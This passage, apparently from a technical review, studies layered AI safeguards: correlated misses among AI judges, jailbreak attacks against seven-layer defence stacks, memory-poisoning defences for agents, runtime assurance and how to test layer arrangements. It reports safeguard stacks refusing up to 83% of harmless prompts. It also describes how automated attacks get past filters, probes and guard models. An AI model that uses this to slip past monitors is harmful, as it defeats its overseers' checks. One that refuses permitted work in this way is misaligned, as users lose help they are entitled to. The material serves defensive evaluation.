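Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar loss outside safety. Nine language models from seven families answered questions about how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and the majority decided. Kohli estimated the number of effective votes as

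k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of judges could provide more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of the questions and the best single judge on 71.8%. The two measures are not interchangeable, since Kohli's describes a majority vote and Yang's a stack in which any gate can block.

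Yang's measure can overstate how much a weak gate adds. In the study, a blocklist of 50 patterns missed 86% of the harmful actions. If such a list caught nothing that a judge with a 10.5% miss rate had missed, the pair would still score about 1.87 layers, because the list's high miss rate raises g to 0.30 while P stays at 0.105. Yang therefore reports the lowest score each stack could get, which is its score if the other gates also miss everything the most accurate gate misses. On 558 command scripts from another research team, where every gate missed most cases, the rules and judges scored a little under halfway between that minimum and the score for independent gates.

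A high score doesn't make a gate useful either, because a rule set that misses 53% of harmful actions lets through about half of what its partner misses, even when the two are independent.

### Is a referral to a human a catch or a miss?

The gates in Yang's study could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a human for review. The GPT-5.5 judge sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions for review, while the other gates each sent between 2 and 17. Referrals count as catches in the figures so far, except in the result on the 558 scripts and the 62% at the top of the difficulty range, where they count as misses. If nobody is available to review the actions, referrals should count as misses, which changes several conclusions.

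| Result | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation of its misses with other judges' misses | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Comparisons, on the largest set of actions, in which rules plus a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Harmful actions it adds to the other three judges' catches | 21 | 13 |
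| Equivalent layers when paired with another judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

In the middle column, GPT-5.5 is by far the most accurate judge and the least correlated with the others. In the right-hand column, its accuracy and its overlap with the other judges are ordinary. Yang says all five conclusions reverse, but the last two only weaken. The two kinds of pair differ more under the stricter count, where two judges amount to 1.22 to 1.44 layers and the rules and a judge amount to 1.86 to 2.09.

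The stricter count also shows that a gate's own accuracy is a poor guide to its value in a stack. The rules missed 13.9% of harmful actions and a fourth judge missed 13.3%. Yang added each to the four possible stacks of three judges. In total, the stacks newly caught 86 harmful actions with the rules and 22 with the fourth judge.

Improving one layer can add nothing to the stack. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1%, but all the three-judge stacks already caught the actions that the new rules caught. A developer who tested the rule layer alone would have recorded an improvement. By contrast, the blocklist that missed 86% added nine catches.

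### Three questions about one stack

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed study a stack in which some layers change what the model writes. They placed seven layers around Vicuna-7B, an open language model from 2023, and repeated the work with Llama 2 7B, from the same year. The layers run in this order:

1. A likelihood filter blocks text that the model finds improbable.
2. A token filter blocks text with unusual combinations of characters or words.
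3. A probe reads the model's activations halfway through its network and blocks prompts that appear harmful.
4. A second probe does the same near the start of the network.
5. A guard model checks the prompt and, later, the reply.
6. A refusal prompt, added to the system prompt, makes the model readier to decline.
7. A voting layer has the model answer four slightly altered copies of the prompt, sorts the results into refusals and answers, and returns one from the larger group.

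The first five are gates, and the last two change how the model responds.

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three questions that tests of such a stack can answer.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Can an attacker obtain the same harmful replies past each layer? | Attack every layer separately, adapting the prompts to it |
| Do two layers fail on the same prompt? | Give both layers identical prompts |
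| What gets through the complete stack? | Attack the complete stack |

Two layers that each fail when tested alone could still block those attacks when stacked. An attacker might need a different prompt to defeat each layer on the same harmful request, and each layer might catch the prompt that defeats the other.

For the first question, the researchers ran automated attacks on 100 harmful requests, three times for each layer. Leaving out the guard, the correlations between the layers' failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Repeated runs of the same attack on the model without any safety layers had an average correlation of 0.62, and no pair of layers overlapped detectably more than that. Allowing for how easily the unprotected model gave in to each request removed 71% of the average correlation between layers. The layers do fail on similar requests, but this test does not establish that they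 share blind spots of their own.

For the second question, every layer received the same 800 attack prompts. The likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so both always returned the unprotected model's reply. The guard blocked 786. Without these counts, a table of correlations would have suggested that the filter and the probe had the same blind spot.

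### Harmless prompts that only the stack refused

Alotaibi and Ahmed also gave 100 harmless prompts to each layer alone and to the complete stack. They counted it as a refusal if either a layer blocked the prompt or the model declined to answer.

| Layer or stack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Model without safety layers | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 8% |
| Token filter | 8% |
| Early probe | 15% |
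| Voting layer | 20% |
| Middle probe | 26% |
| Guard model | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | 39% |
| Refused with at least one of the seven layers | 60% |
| Prediction if the layers refused independently | 81% |
| Complete stack | 83% |

A stack of ideal gates would have refused exactly the 60 prompts that at least one layer refused alone. This stack refused those 60 and 23 of the 40 prompts that every layer had let through. Shared blind spots cannot cause a refusal that no layer produces alone, so these 23 refusals are direct evidence of interference. Chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain them. When the researchers reran 700 attack prompts under the same conditions, only about 6% of the replies differed, usually after several hundred identical characters.

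The independence formula came close to the right total by luck. It leaves out the overlap between the layers' refusals, which lowers the true total, and the interference between layers, which raises it. It also counts the model's own refusals seven times, because every layer's test included the model.

Tests can also overstate how many harmful requests a layer stops if they count the model's own refusals as the layer's. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the two separately in a system with one text guard. When the guard received the same text as the model, it produced only 41 to 45% of the refusals, and the model produced the rest.

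The 23 extra refusals most likely come from combining the refusal prompt with the voting layer. The voting layer's own test used the ordinary system prompt, but in the stack the model answers each altered copy under the refusal prompt. The model may refuse a request after both changes that it would still answer after either one alone, as happened with the pairs of cautious defences that Long and colleagues tested.

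Removing the guard barely changed the result, so the guard is not the main cause. The six remaining layers together refused 82% of the prompts, although only 56% were refused by at least one of those layers running alone. The study did not test the refusal prompt and the voting layer as a pair on these prompts, so their role remains an inference. Alotaibi and Ahmed also suggest that the probes read activations that these two layers have altered, but they describe the probes as examining the raw prompt before either layer acts.

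The complete stack refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts (99.5%) from a benchmark that measures excessive refusal, while tests of the individual layers predicted 90%. Llama 2 gave no useful comparison because at least one layer refused every harmless prompt on its own.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, report a similar contrast between gates and layers that change the prompt. They measured how much each defence lowered a usefulness score, which compares a model's replies to ordinary requests with those of a reference model. Two gates that check the reply lowered the score by 4.1% and 6.8% separately and by 7.4% together, so their effects mostly overlapped. Two layers that change the prompt lowered it by 1.5% and 6.7% separately, and by 9.7% or 13.9% together, depending on their order. Both combined reductions were larger than the sum of the separate ones.

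Current stacks typically have refusal rates far below 83%. Luo and Han tested three recommended combinations of layers on GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The models refused none of 250 harmless prompts without defences and between 1.2% and 8.0% with the combinations. A combination with a layer that modifies the prompt led to about as many refusals as a similar one made only of gates. Luo and Han had chosen the layers partly for their small effect on usefulness, selecting the best at each stage before combining the stages. They acknowledge that this can overlook interactions between stages.

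### Why the extra misses prove less

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main experiment, the complete seven-layer stack let through 2.3% of attacks. The guard alone let through 3.0%, so adding the other six layers lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, while false refusals rose from 26% to 83%. The other layers might help more against a different attacker. A second automated attacker got 19% of its attempts past the guard, although it tried far fewer prompts per request.

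The researchers removed the guard so that they would have more failures to count when comparing the prediction with the result. The six remaining layers let through 57% of the attacks. The prediction was 47%, the share of attempts in which the separate attacks had defeated all six layers. The best single layer let through 65%, so the stack improved on it by about 7 percentage points instead of the expected 17.

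Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interaction between the layers, but part of it would appear even if the layers did not interact. Their automated attack relies on chance, so two runs succeed on somewhat different requests. Against the unprotected model, each run succeeded on about 74% of requests, and the correlation between runs was 0.62. With these figures, the formula for two correlated layers gives about 67% as the share of requests on which both runs succeed. If two layers did nothing, the predicted attack success rate would therefore be about 67%, while the measured rate would be about 74%.

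The likelihood filter and the token filter in the study come very close to this case. Each blocked almost none of the attacks, and together they let through 72%, compared with a prediction of 65%. When a prediction is based on six separate attacks, chance has more opportunities to lower it, so the gap between 57% and 47% could come from interference or from randomness in the attack. The same problem affects the result on Llama 2, where the six layers let through 6.3% and the prediction was 1.3%. It doesn't affect the results on harmless prompts, because those prompts were the same in every test.

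Both models are small and old by current standards, and the attacks used only single messages, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a modern commercial stack would perform.

### Four defences for an agent's memory

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the downsides of a stack when nobody attacks it. The study used an agent that stores facts from a conversation and retrieves them to answer later questions. An attacker could plant false memories in such an agent, which the stack's four defences are meant to prevent. A phrase filter blocks messages with known suspicious wording, and a source check blocks messages that do not come from the user. An anomaly detector uses a language model to flag suspicious messages. A memory checker uses the same model to assess each retrieved memory, and drops any that it rates untrustworthy.

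Bhowmik ran each defence alone and all four together on five long, harmless conversations, with 750 messages and 255 questions, and repeated every run three times. Models process text in units called tokens, so extra tokens raise running costs.

| Defence | How often it acted | Extra tokens | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase filter | never | 0% | +0.7 |
| Source check | never | 0% | +0.8 |
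| Anomaly detector | 0.4% of messages | 1.5% | +4.7 |
| Memory checker | 2.2% of retrieved memories | 3.0% | +0.6 |
| All four | 0.4% of messages, 1.3% of retrieved memories | 4.5% | +4.7 |

The layers' token use simply added up. No arrangement caused a detectable loss of accuracy, but the margins of error were 2.4 to 4.6 points, so a small loss could have gone undetected. Bhowmik does not treat the gain of 4.7 points as a benefit. In three of the five conversations, the anomaly detector blocked one message, which changed the memories the agent extracted afterwards. In one of those three, only 31% of the answers still matched the undefended agent's word for word. Stored memories also varied between runs, so one conversation showed a 9-point change even with the source check, which never acted.

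The anomaly detector can therefore affect later layers. It leaves accepted messages unchanged, but blocking one changes the store from which the memory checker later receives its items. The memory checker dropped 1.3% of memories in the stack and 2.2% alone, but Bhowmik does not interpret the difference as an interaction because the two runs used different stores. The filters also acted so rarely that they had little opportunity to affect one another. These results therefore cannot show whether the defences would interfere under attack, or whether they share blind spots, since only harmful messages could reveal those blind spots.

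Some of the memory checker's errors also did not show up in the accuracy score. When it ran alone, the checker withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of the questions. A review of 50 withheld memories found a good reason for withholding only two, but withholding most of the others did not change the answer.

Changing the model can distort even a test of one layer. In an earlier version of the study, the memory checker seemed to lower accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik had run the checker and the answers on one model and the undefended comparison on another, and later found that the change of model accounted for 2.9 of those points. Yang had a related problem when the supplier used a different model version from the one requested for 50 of one judge's 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the change was visible only in the logged model name.

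The clearest interference in Bhowmik's study occurred before the reported runs. Bhowmik built the stack by wrapping the defences around one another, with the memory store at the centre. The memory checker was designed to access the store directly, but in the stack it reached another defence instead and failed on every question. It had worked alone, and it worked in the stack once Bhowmik changed how it located the store. The fault was easy to notice because it caused an error each time. If the checker had instead passed every memory without an error, accuracy on these harmless conversations would probably have looked normal, and the stack would have had one fewer working defence than intended.

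## How can a stack be built and tested so that its guarantees hold?

An engineer can guarantee a stack's output without knowing how its layers interfere. The last step checks the output against every constraint and releases it only if it passes them all. Otherwise it releases a fallback that satisfies every constraint. Write C for the set of outputs that satisfy all the constraints, y for what the earlier layers produce and f for the fallback:

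G(y) = y if y is in C, and G(y) = f otherwise.

If f is in C, everything that G releases is in C. This holds for any y, even if the earlier layers undo one another's work or run in the wrong order.

With the cap of 10, the layer that rounds up to a multiple of 4, and a fallback of 8, an input of 11 ends in a violation in either order, so the gate releases 8 both times. The same happens for every input above 8, and inputs of 8 or less pass as before. The gate also removes the order dependence here, but it won't always. In the motor example that started at (1, 2), the two orders gave different speeds that both satisfied the constraints, and the gate would release whichever it received.

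### When the premises fail

The guarantee covers only what the checks measure. A program can check a cap exactly, but detecting insults takes a classifier, which can make mistakes. If a share v of the outputs reaching the gate break a constraint and the check misses a share m of those, then v × m of all outputs break the constraint and still get through. If v is 5% and m is 10%, that is one output in 200. Earlier layers still help by lowering v, but they may leave mostly the hard cases, which raises m. The gate must also come after any formatter, for the same reason as the online shop's output check.

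A suitable fallback may not exist. If the output must be a positive multiple of 4 and also at most 3, no number qualifies, so the gate would have nothing to release. The chatbot that must give out a crisis line's number could not fall back on a plain refusal, but it could use a fixed refusal that includes the number if the ban on phone numbers exempts crisis lines.

Machines pose a harder problem, because an aeroplane cannot stop in the air while its software decides what to do.

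### A backup that can take over

Engineers who apply the final-gate idea to machines call it runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes its usual form, in which a primary controller proposes commands, a monitor checks for danger, and a simpler, verified backup takes over when necessary. The primary controller may be a person or software too complex to verify.

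Their main example is Auto GCAS, a system that keeps F-16 fighters from hitting the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

A state can be safe now and still lead to an unavoidable collision. Suppose a robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared and is d metres from a wall. It needs v²/2 metres to stop from speed v, so it can avoid the wall only if

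v² ≤ 2d.

At 2 metres from the wall, the robot can stop in time if it is moving at 2 metres per second, but not at 3. A monitor that only checked whether the robot had hit the wall would allow both speeds.

The monitor should therefore check whether the backup would still work after the proposed command. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) states this as a rule that passes the command if the predicted next state is in the safe set and uses the backup command otherwise. If the machine starts in the safe set and the backup always keeps it there, every step ends in the safe set, because the monitor passes only commands that it predicts will do the same.

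A ground vehicle's backup manoeuvre can end in a stop. For aeroplanes, Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling, and for spacecraft, safe orbits. Before each command, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre and approve the command only if the simulation safely reaches one of these end states. The backup planner then doesn't have to find a new safe path every time, because the vehicle can follow the last one the monitor approved. All of this depends on the prediction model, so a real machine needs margins for the model's errors.

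An aircraft may have separate recovery systems for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones, and these can call for opposite manoeuvres, as TCAS and terrain warnings can. A modular design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. It is easier to verify in parts, but it may enter a no-fly zone to avoid the ground. Only an integrated design looks for a manoeuvre that satisfies all the constraints together, for example by rejecting any escape from another aircraft that would hit the ground. According to Hobbs and colleagues, integration costs much more and takes longer.

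### Keeping the fallback rare

A fallback that takes over too often makes a sound system useless. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. Hobbs and colleagues say this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

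To decide when the system should act, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. A recovery counts as a nuisance if it starts while the pilot still has more than 1.5 seconds left.

The first requirement also prevents dangerous recoveries. Auto GCAS does not act during aerial refuelling or after a failure in a system it relies on. If it acted on data from a faulty navigation sensor, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

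Even a well-timed fallback can prevent a machine from finishing its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that earlier methods mainly check local safety, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Its framework also checks whether a command leaves the vehicle enough budget to reach the remaining checkpoints.

Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would do or where engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively. The extra parts add cost and can fail too.

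### Contracts between layers

Contracts between layers can prevent interference, rather than leaving a final gate to catch its results. An assume-guarantee contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares such contracts to component datasheets. In a serial stack, each layer's guarantees must satisfy the next layer's assumptions. A safety layer also needs a list of what it must not change, or it could meet its own contract and still undo an earlier guarantee.

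| Layer | Assumes | Guarantees | Must preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | a whole number | at most 12 | nothing |
| Rounding up | a whole number | a multiple of 4 | at most 12 |

The last entry makes the survival test part of the contract. With a cap of 10, the test would fail, and the team would find the fault before running anything. In the online shop's stack, the formatter's contract would have barred it from joining separated digits after the check for account numbers.

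Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, apply this idea to the controls around an AI agent. They write each layer's contract as

Cᵢ = (Aᵢ, Gᵢ, Pᵢ, Mᵢ),

where A holds its assumptions, G its guarantees, P the fields it must preserve and M the changes it may make. Suppose a gateway approves a payment to "merchant 9", and a later component replaces that label with a bank account number. A digital signature shows which component made the change but not whether the account belongs to the merchant. Their system accepts the change only with signed evidence from a trusted directory that links the two values.

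Zheng and Yang tested the system on 32 kinds of fault in four settings, with 20 attacks for each of the 128 combinations. It prevented harm in all 2,560 attacks, completed all 700 harmless tasks and referred 200 ambiguous ones for review. The best of the less complete designs allowed harm in 65.6% of the attacks. Removing individual rules from the full system let 4 to 24 of the combinations cause harm. Zheng and Yang, who founded a security company, wrote both the faults and the defence. They present the results as a check that the design meets its specification, not as an estimate of real attack rates.

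Contracts are harder to write for a language model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) notes that a model's specification consists of prompts and that its behaviour varies from run to run, so the framework the paper builds on uses probabilities instead of certainties. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) grades how strongly a program enforces each constraint on a model. The weakest grade is a request in the prompt, the next is a check in code, and the strongest is "capability-bound", as when a chatbot cannot reveal card numbers because it never receives them. If a later layer relies on something that only a prompt requests, the engineer should add a check between the model and that layer.

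### Giving two layers the same constraint

A contract can also show that an earlier layer must account for a constraint that a later layer enforces. *Multi-Layered Safety for Legged Robots* (Grandia, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) studied this on ANYmal, a four-legged robot that had to trot across stepping stones. A planner chooses the robot's movements some way ahead, 30 times a second, and a controller turns the plan into motor commands 400 times a second.

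Each swinging foot must stay inside a region that shrinks to the next foothold as the foot comes down. Let h be the foot's margin inside that region. The planner enforces

ψ = ḣ + γh ≥ 0,

and the controller enforces ψ̇ ≥ −ξψ, where γ and ξ are positive gains. This is the same two-stage barrier as for the drone's height. Grandia and colleagues compared five designs in simulation. Some planners constrained only where the foot landed, without the barrier.

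| Constraint in the planner | Constraint in the controller | Steps taken | Missteps | Swing time outside the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Barrier | 28 | 5 | 22% |
| Barrier | None | 140 | 6 | 5% |
| Landing point | None | 140 | 5 | 31% |
| Landing point | Barrier | 140 | 0 | 5% |
| Barrier | Barrier | 140 | 0 | 1% |

In the first row, only the controller, the last layer, had the constraint. The planner ignored the stones, and the controller's abrupt corrections soon destabilised the robot. With the constraint only in the planner, the robot crossed but made a few missteps, averaging 2.5 or 4.3 millimetres. The two designs that constrained both layers avoided missteps. When both layers used the barrier, the controller no longer had to correct plans that violated it.

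The last design also worked on the real robot, where Grandia and colleagues report that it rarely violated the constraints. They didn't compare the other designs on hardware. They mapped the terrain beforehand and shrank each foothold by 5 centimetres to allow for errors in the robot's estimate of its position. They also added a correction to the motor commands that could break the barrier condition, so the mathematical guarantee did not fully apply to the robot.

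### Which arrangements to test

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends testing each risk in the layer most responsible for it, while allowing for interactions between layers. Those interactions make testing laborious, because both the choice of layers and their order can affect the result. Seven layers have 2⁷ = 128 subsets, and all seven can be ordered in 7! = 5,040 ways. Counting every order of every subset gives 13,700 arrangements.

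| Test of a seven-layer stack | Arrangements | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No layers | 1 | what the model refuses or gets wrong by itself |
| Each layer alone | 7 | each layer's own misses and false refusals |
| Complete stack | 1 | what users and attackers will face |
| Complete stack without one layer | 7 | what each layer adds to the others |
| Ordered pairs | 42 | undoing and order dependence between two layers |
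| All subsets in one order | 128 | interactions among any number of layers in that order |
| All full orders | 5,040 | every effect of order on the complete stack |

Testing should start with the first four rows, which take only 16 arrangements. The tester should run the same items through every arrangement and keep the result for each item as well as the totals. If reruns of the same arrangement rarely differ, a harmless prompt that only the complete stack refuses is a sign of interference. If the system has a final gate, the tester should also count how often the system used the fallback.

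The next tests should cover pairs in which one layer can change what the other reads. In the seven-layer stack from *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, only 3 of the 21 pairs meet this condition in the deployed order. Four gates judge the original prompt before any layer changes it. The guard model also checks the reply, which the refusal prompt and the voting layer can both alter, and those two layers can affect each other. To confirm this reasoning, the tester should run the gates without the refusal prompt and the voting layer and check that they behave as ideal gates.

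If nobody knows how the layers work, a covering array can cover every pair of layers in fewer tests. *FairSense* (2025) uses 12 configurations, instead of all 1,024, to cover every on-off combination of any two among ten settings. For seven layers, six tests are enough. One test has every layer off, which covers the case where both layers in a pair are off. Each layer is then on in a different set of three of the other five tests. Any two of these sets share at least one test, so every pair is on together at least once. Because the sets differ, each layer in a pair is also on without the other at least once.

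This method assumes that most failures involve few factors (*TestifAI*, 2026). Pairwise tests do not cover every larger combination (*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, 2026), so they can miss a conflict among three constraints, as with the robot filters that were compatible in pairs. Some combinations may also be impossible, for instance because one guardrail depends on another. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) reports that testers often make a plan that ignores such restrictions and then adjust it. They should then check that the adjusted plan still covers every permitted pair.

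Testing the order of the layers requires a different plan. *Testing Event Sequences*, guidance from the US standards institute NIST, points out that a sequence and its reverse together include every pair of events in both orders. For a stack of seven layers, two tests of the complete stack can therefore replace 42 tests of pairs, though a difference between the two results would not show which pair caused it. With seven events, 12 tests cover every order of any three, and 50 cover every order of any four. The events need not be adjacent. In the sequence-related failure reports that NIST reviewed, the cause was generally that one event came at some point before another.

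A tester can reorder safety layers only within each stage, because a reply check cannot run before the model writes a reply. An early gate may also block an item before it reaches a later pair of layers, so the item never tests that pair even though the test plan includes it. Recording each layer's input and output would show when this happens.

The number of items limits what any of these tests can show. If a stack produces no violations in 300 independent trials, its true violation rate could still be about 1%. The result also applies only to items similar to those tested. In the same seven-layer study, one filter blocked every prompt from one kind of automated attack and none from another.

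### After replacing one layer

An exact final gate keeps its guarantee when an engineer replaces an earlier layer, because the guarantee doesn't depend on that layer. Hobbs and colleagues count this as an advantage of runtime assurance, since engineers can update the primary controller without verifying safety again. Engineers still need to test how often the backup takes over after each update. If the final check is a classifier, replacing an earlier layer may also change its miss rate.

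Without an exact final gate, upgrading a layer to a new version of the same product can change which actions the stack allows. Yang tested two versions of an AI judge on the same actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 4% of the harmful actions and raised false alarms on 20% of the harmless ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 missed 17% and raised false alarms on 1%. A team that upgraded this judge to reduce false alarms would have let through over four times as many harmful actions at that layer.

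Replacing the protected model affects some layers more than others. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, three filters that don't use the protected model each blocked the same share of prompts with both models tested. A probe that reads the model's activations blocked 21% of plain harmful prompts with one model and 44% with the other.

After replacing a layer, a tester should therefore repeat the tests of the new layer alone, the complete stack, and the stack without that layer. The new layer belongs to 12 of the 42 ordered pairs, and only the pairs whose layers can affect each other need new tests. The tester should also develop new attacks for the new stack, since old ones may fail only because they targeted the previous version.

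### Letting a program choose the settings

A program can also search for a good arrangement. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) tests this on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The system prompt could include any combination of four safety instructions, two about attempts to bypass the model's rules and two about requests for malware. A filter on the replies had three modes, giving 2⁴ × 3 = 48 arrangements. A grid search tested them all on 50 malware requests, 50 bypass attempts and 50 harmless prompts.

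Optuna, a program that uses earlier results to choose what to try next, then searched the same grid. It ran 24 trials with 10 prompts of each kind. After putting the measures on a common scale, it minimised

0.4 × malware score + 0.4 × bypass score + 0.1 × harmless score + 0.1 × response time,

where each of the first three scores is the share of replies that a classifier labelled harmful. Abdulkadir then retested the best five arrangements on all the prompts. The search matched the best results from the grid in about an eighth of the time. It used 720 prompts, and the retests used another 750, compared with 7,200 for the grid.

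The table gives averages over 15 of the 16 combinations of instructions.

| Filter mode | Malware replies labelled harmful | Bypass replies labelled harmful | Harmless prompts with replies labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 98% | 40% |
| Mild | 44% | 90% | 22% |
| Strict | 47% | 92% | 28% |

Despite its name, the strict mode blocked less than the mild one. It replaced a reply with a refusal only if the classifier's harm score was at least 0.8, while the mild mode's threshold was 0.5.

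The same classifier filtered the replies and scored the results, which Abdulkadir acknowledges as a source of bias. It may also have labelled refusals as harmful, because it judged each reply together with its prompt. If the scoring threshold was 0.5, the mild filter had already replaced every reply that scored above it, so all the "harmful" replies left in that row were refusals. In that case, the figures are a poor measure of how many attacks succeeded.

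Abdulkadir did not test for interactions between the settings, but the published grid allows a rough check. For two settings, the interaction is

R(both) − R(first) − R(second) + R(neither),

where R is the share of replies labelled harmful. It is zero if the two effects simply add up. With 50 prompts per arrangement, one such comparison has a margin of error of up to about 28 percentage points, too wide to detect most interactions.

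Averaging over the other instructions narrows the margin of error. The instruction against role-play that simulates an unsafe system lowered the harmless score by 8.5 points without a filter, but made almost no difference with the mild filter. The two measures may overlap, since the filter had already replaced many of the replies that the instruction would have improved. But the interaction of about 9 points is no larger than its margin of error, and it is one of many that someone could pick out of the grid. On malware requests, the same instruction lowered the score by about 4 points with or without the mild filter. The grid therefore neither establishes any interaction nor rules out moderate ones. It also couldn't show whether the order of the layers matters, because the order never changed.

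An automatic search can avoid a bad combination without anyone understanding the cause, because it scores each arrangement as a whole. But it tends to select arrangements that scored well by chance on the test prompts. Abdulkadir highlights a fall in the malware score from 48% to 38% when the strict filter ran without any safety instructions. The table's averages for the other arrangements with the strict filter range from 42% to 54%, so much of that fall was probably chance. The selected arrangement needs a final test on prompts that the search never used, with a different judge from the one that filters the replies.
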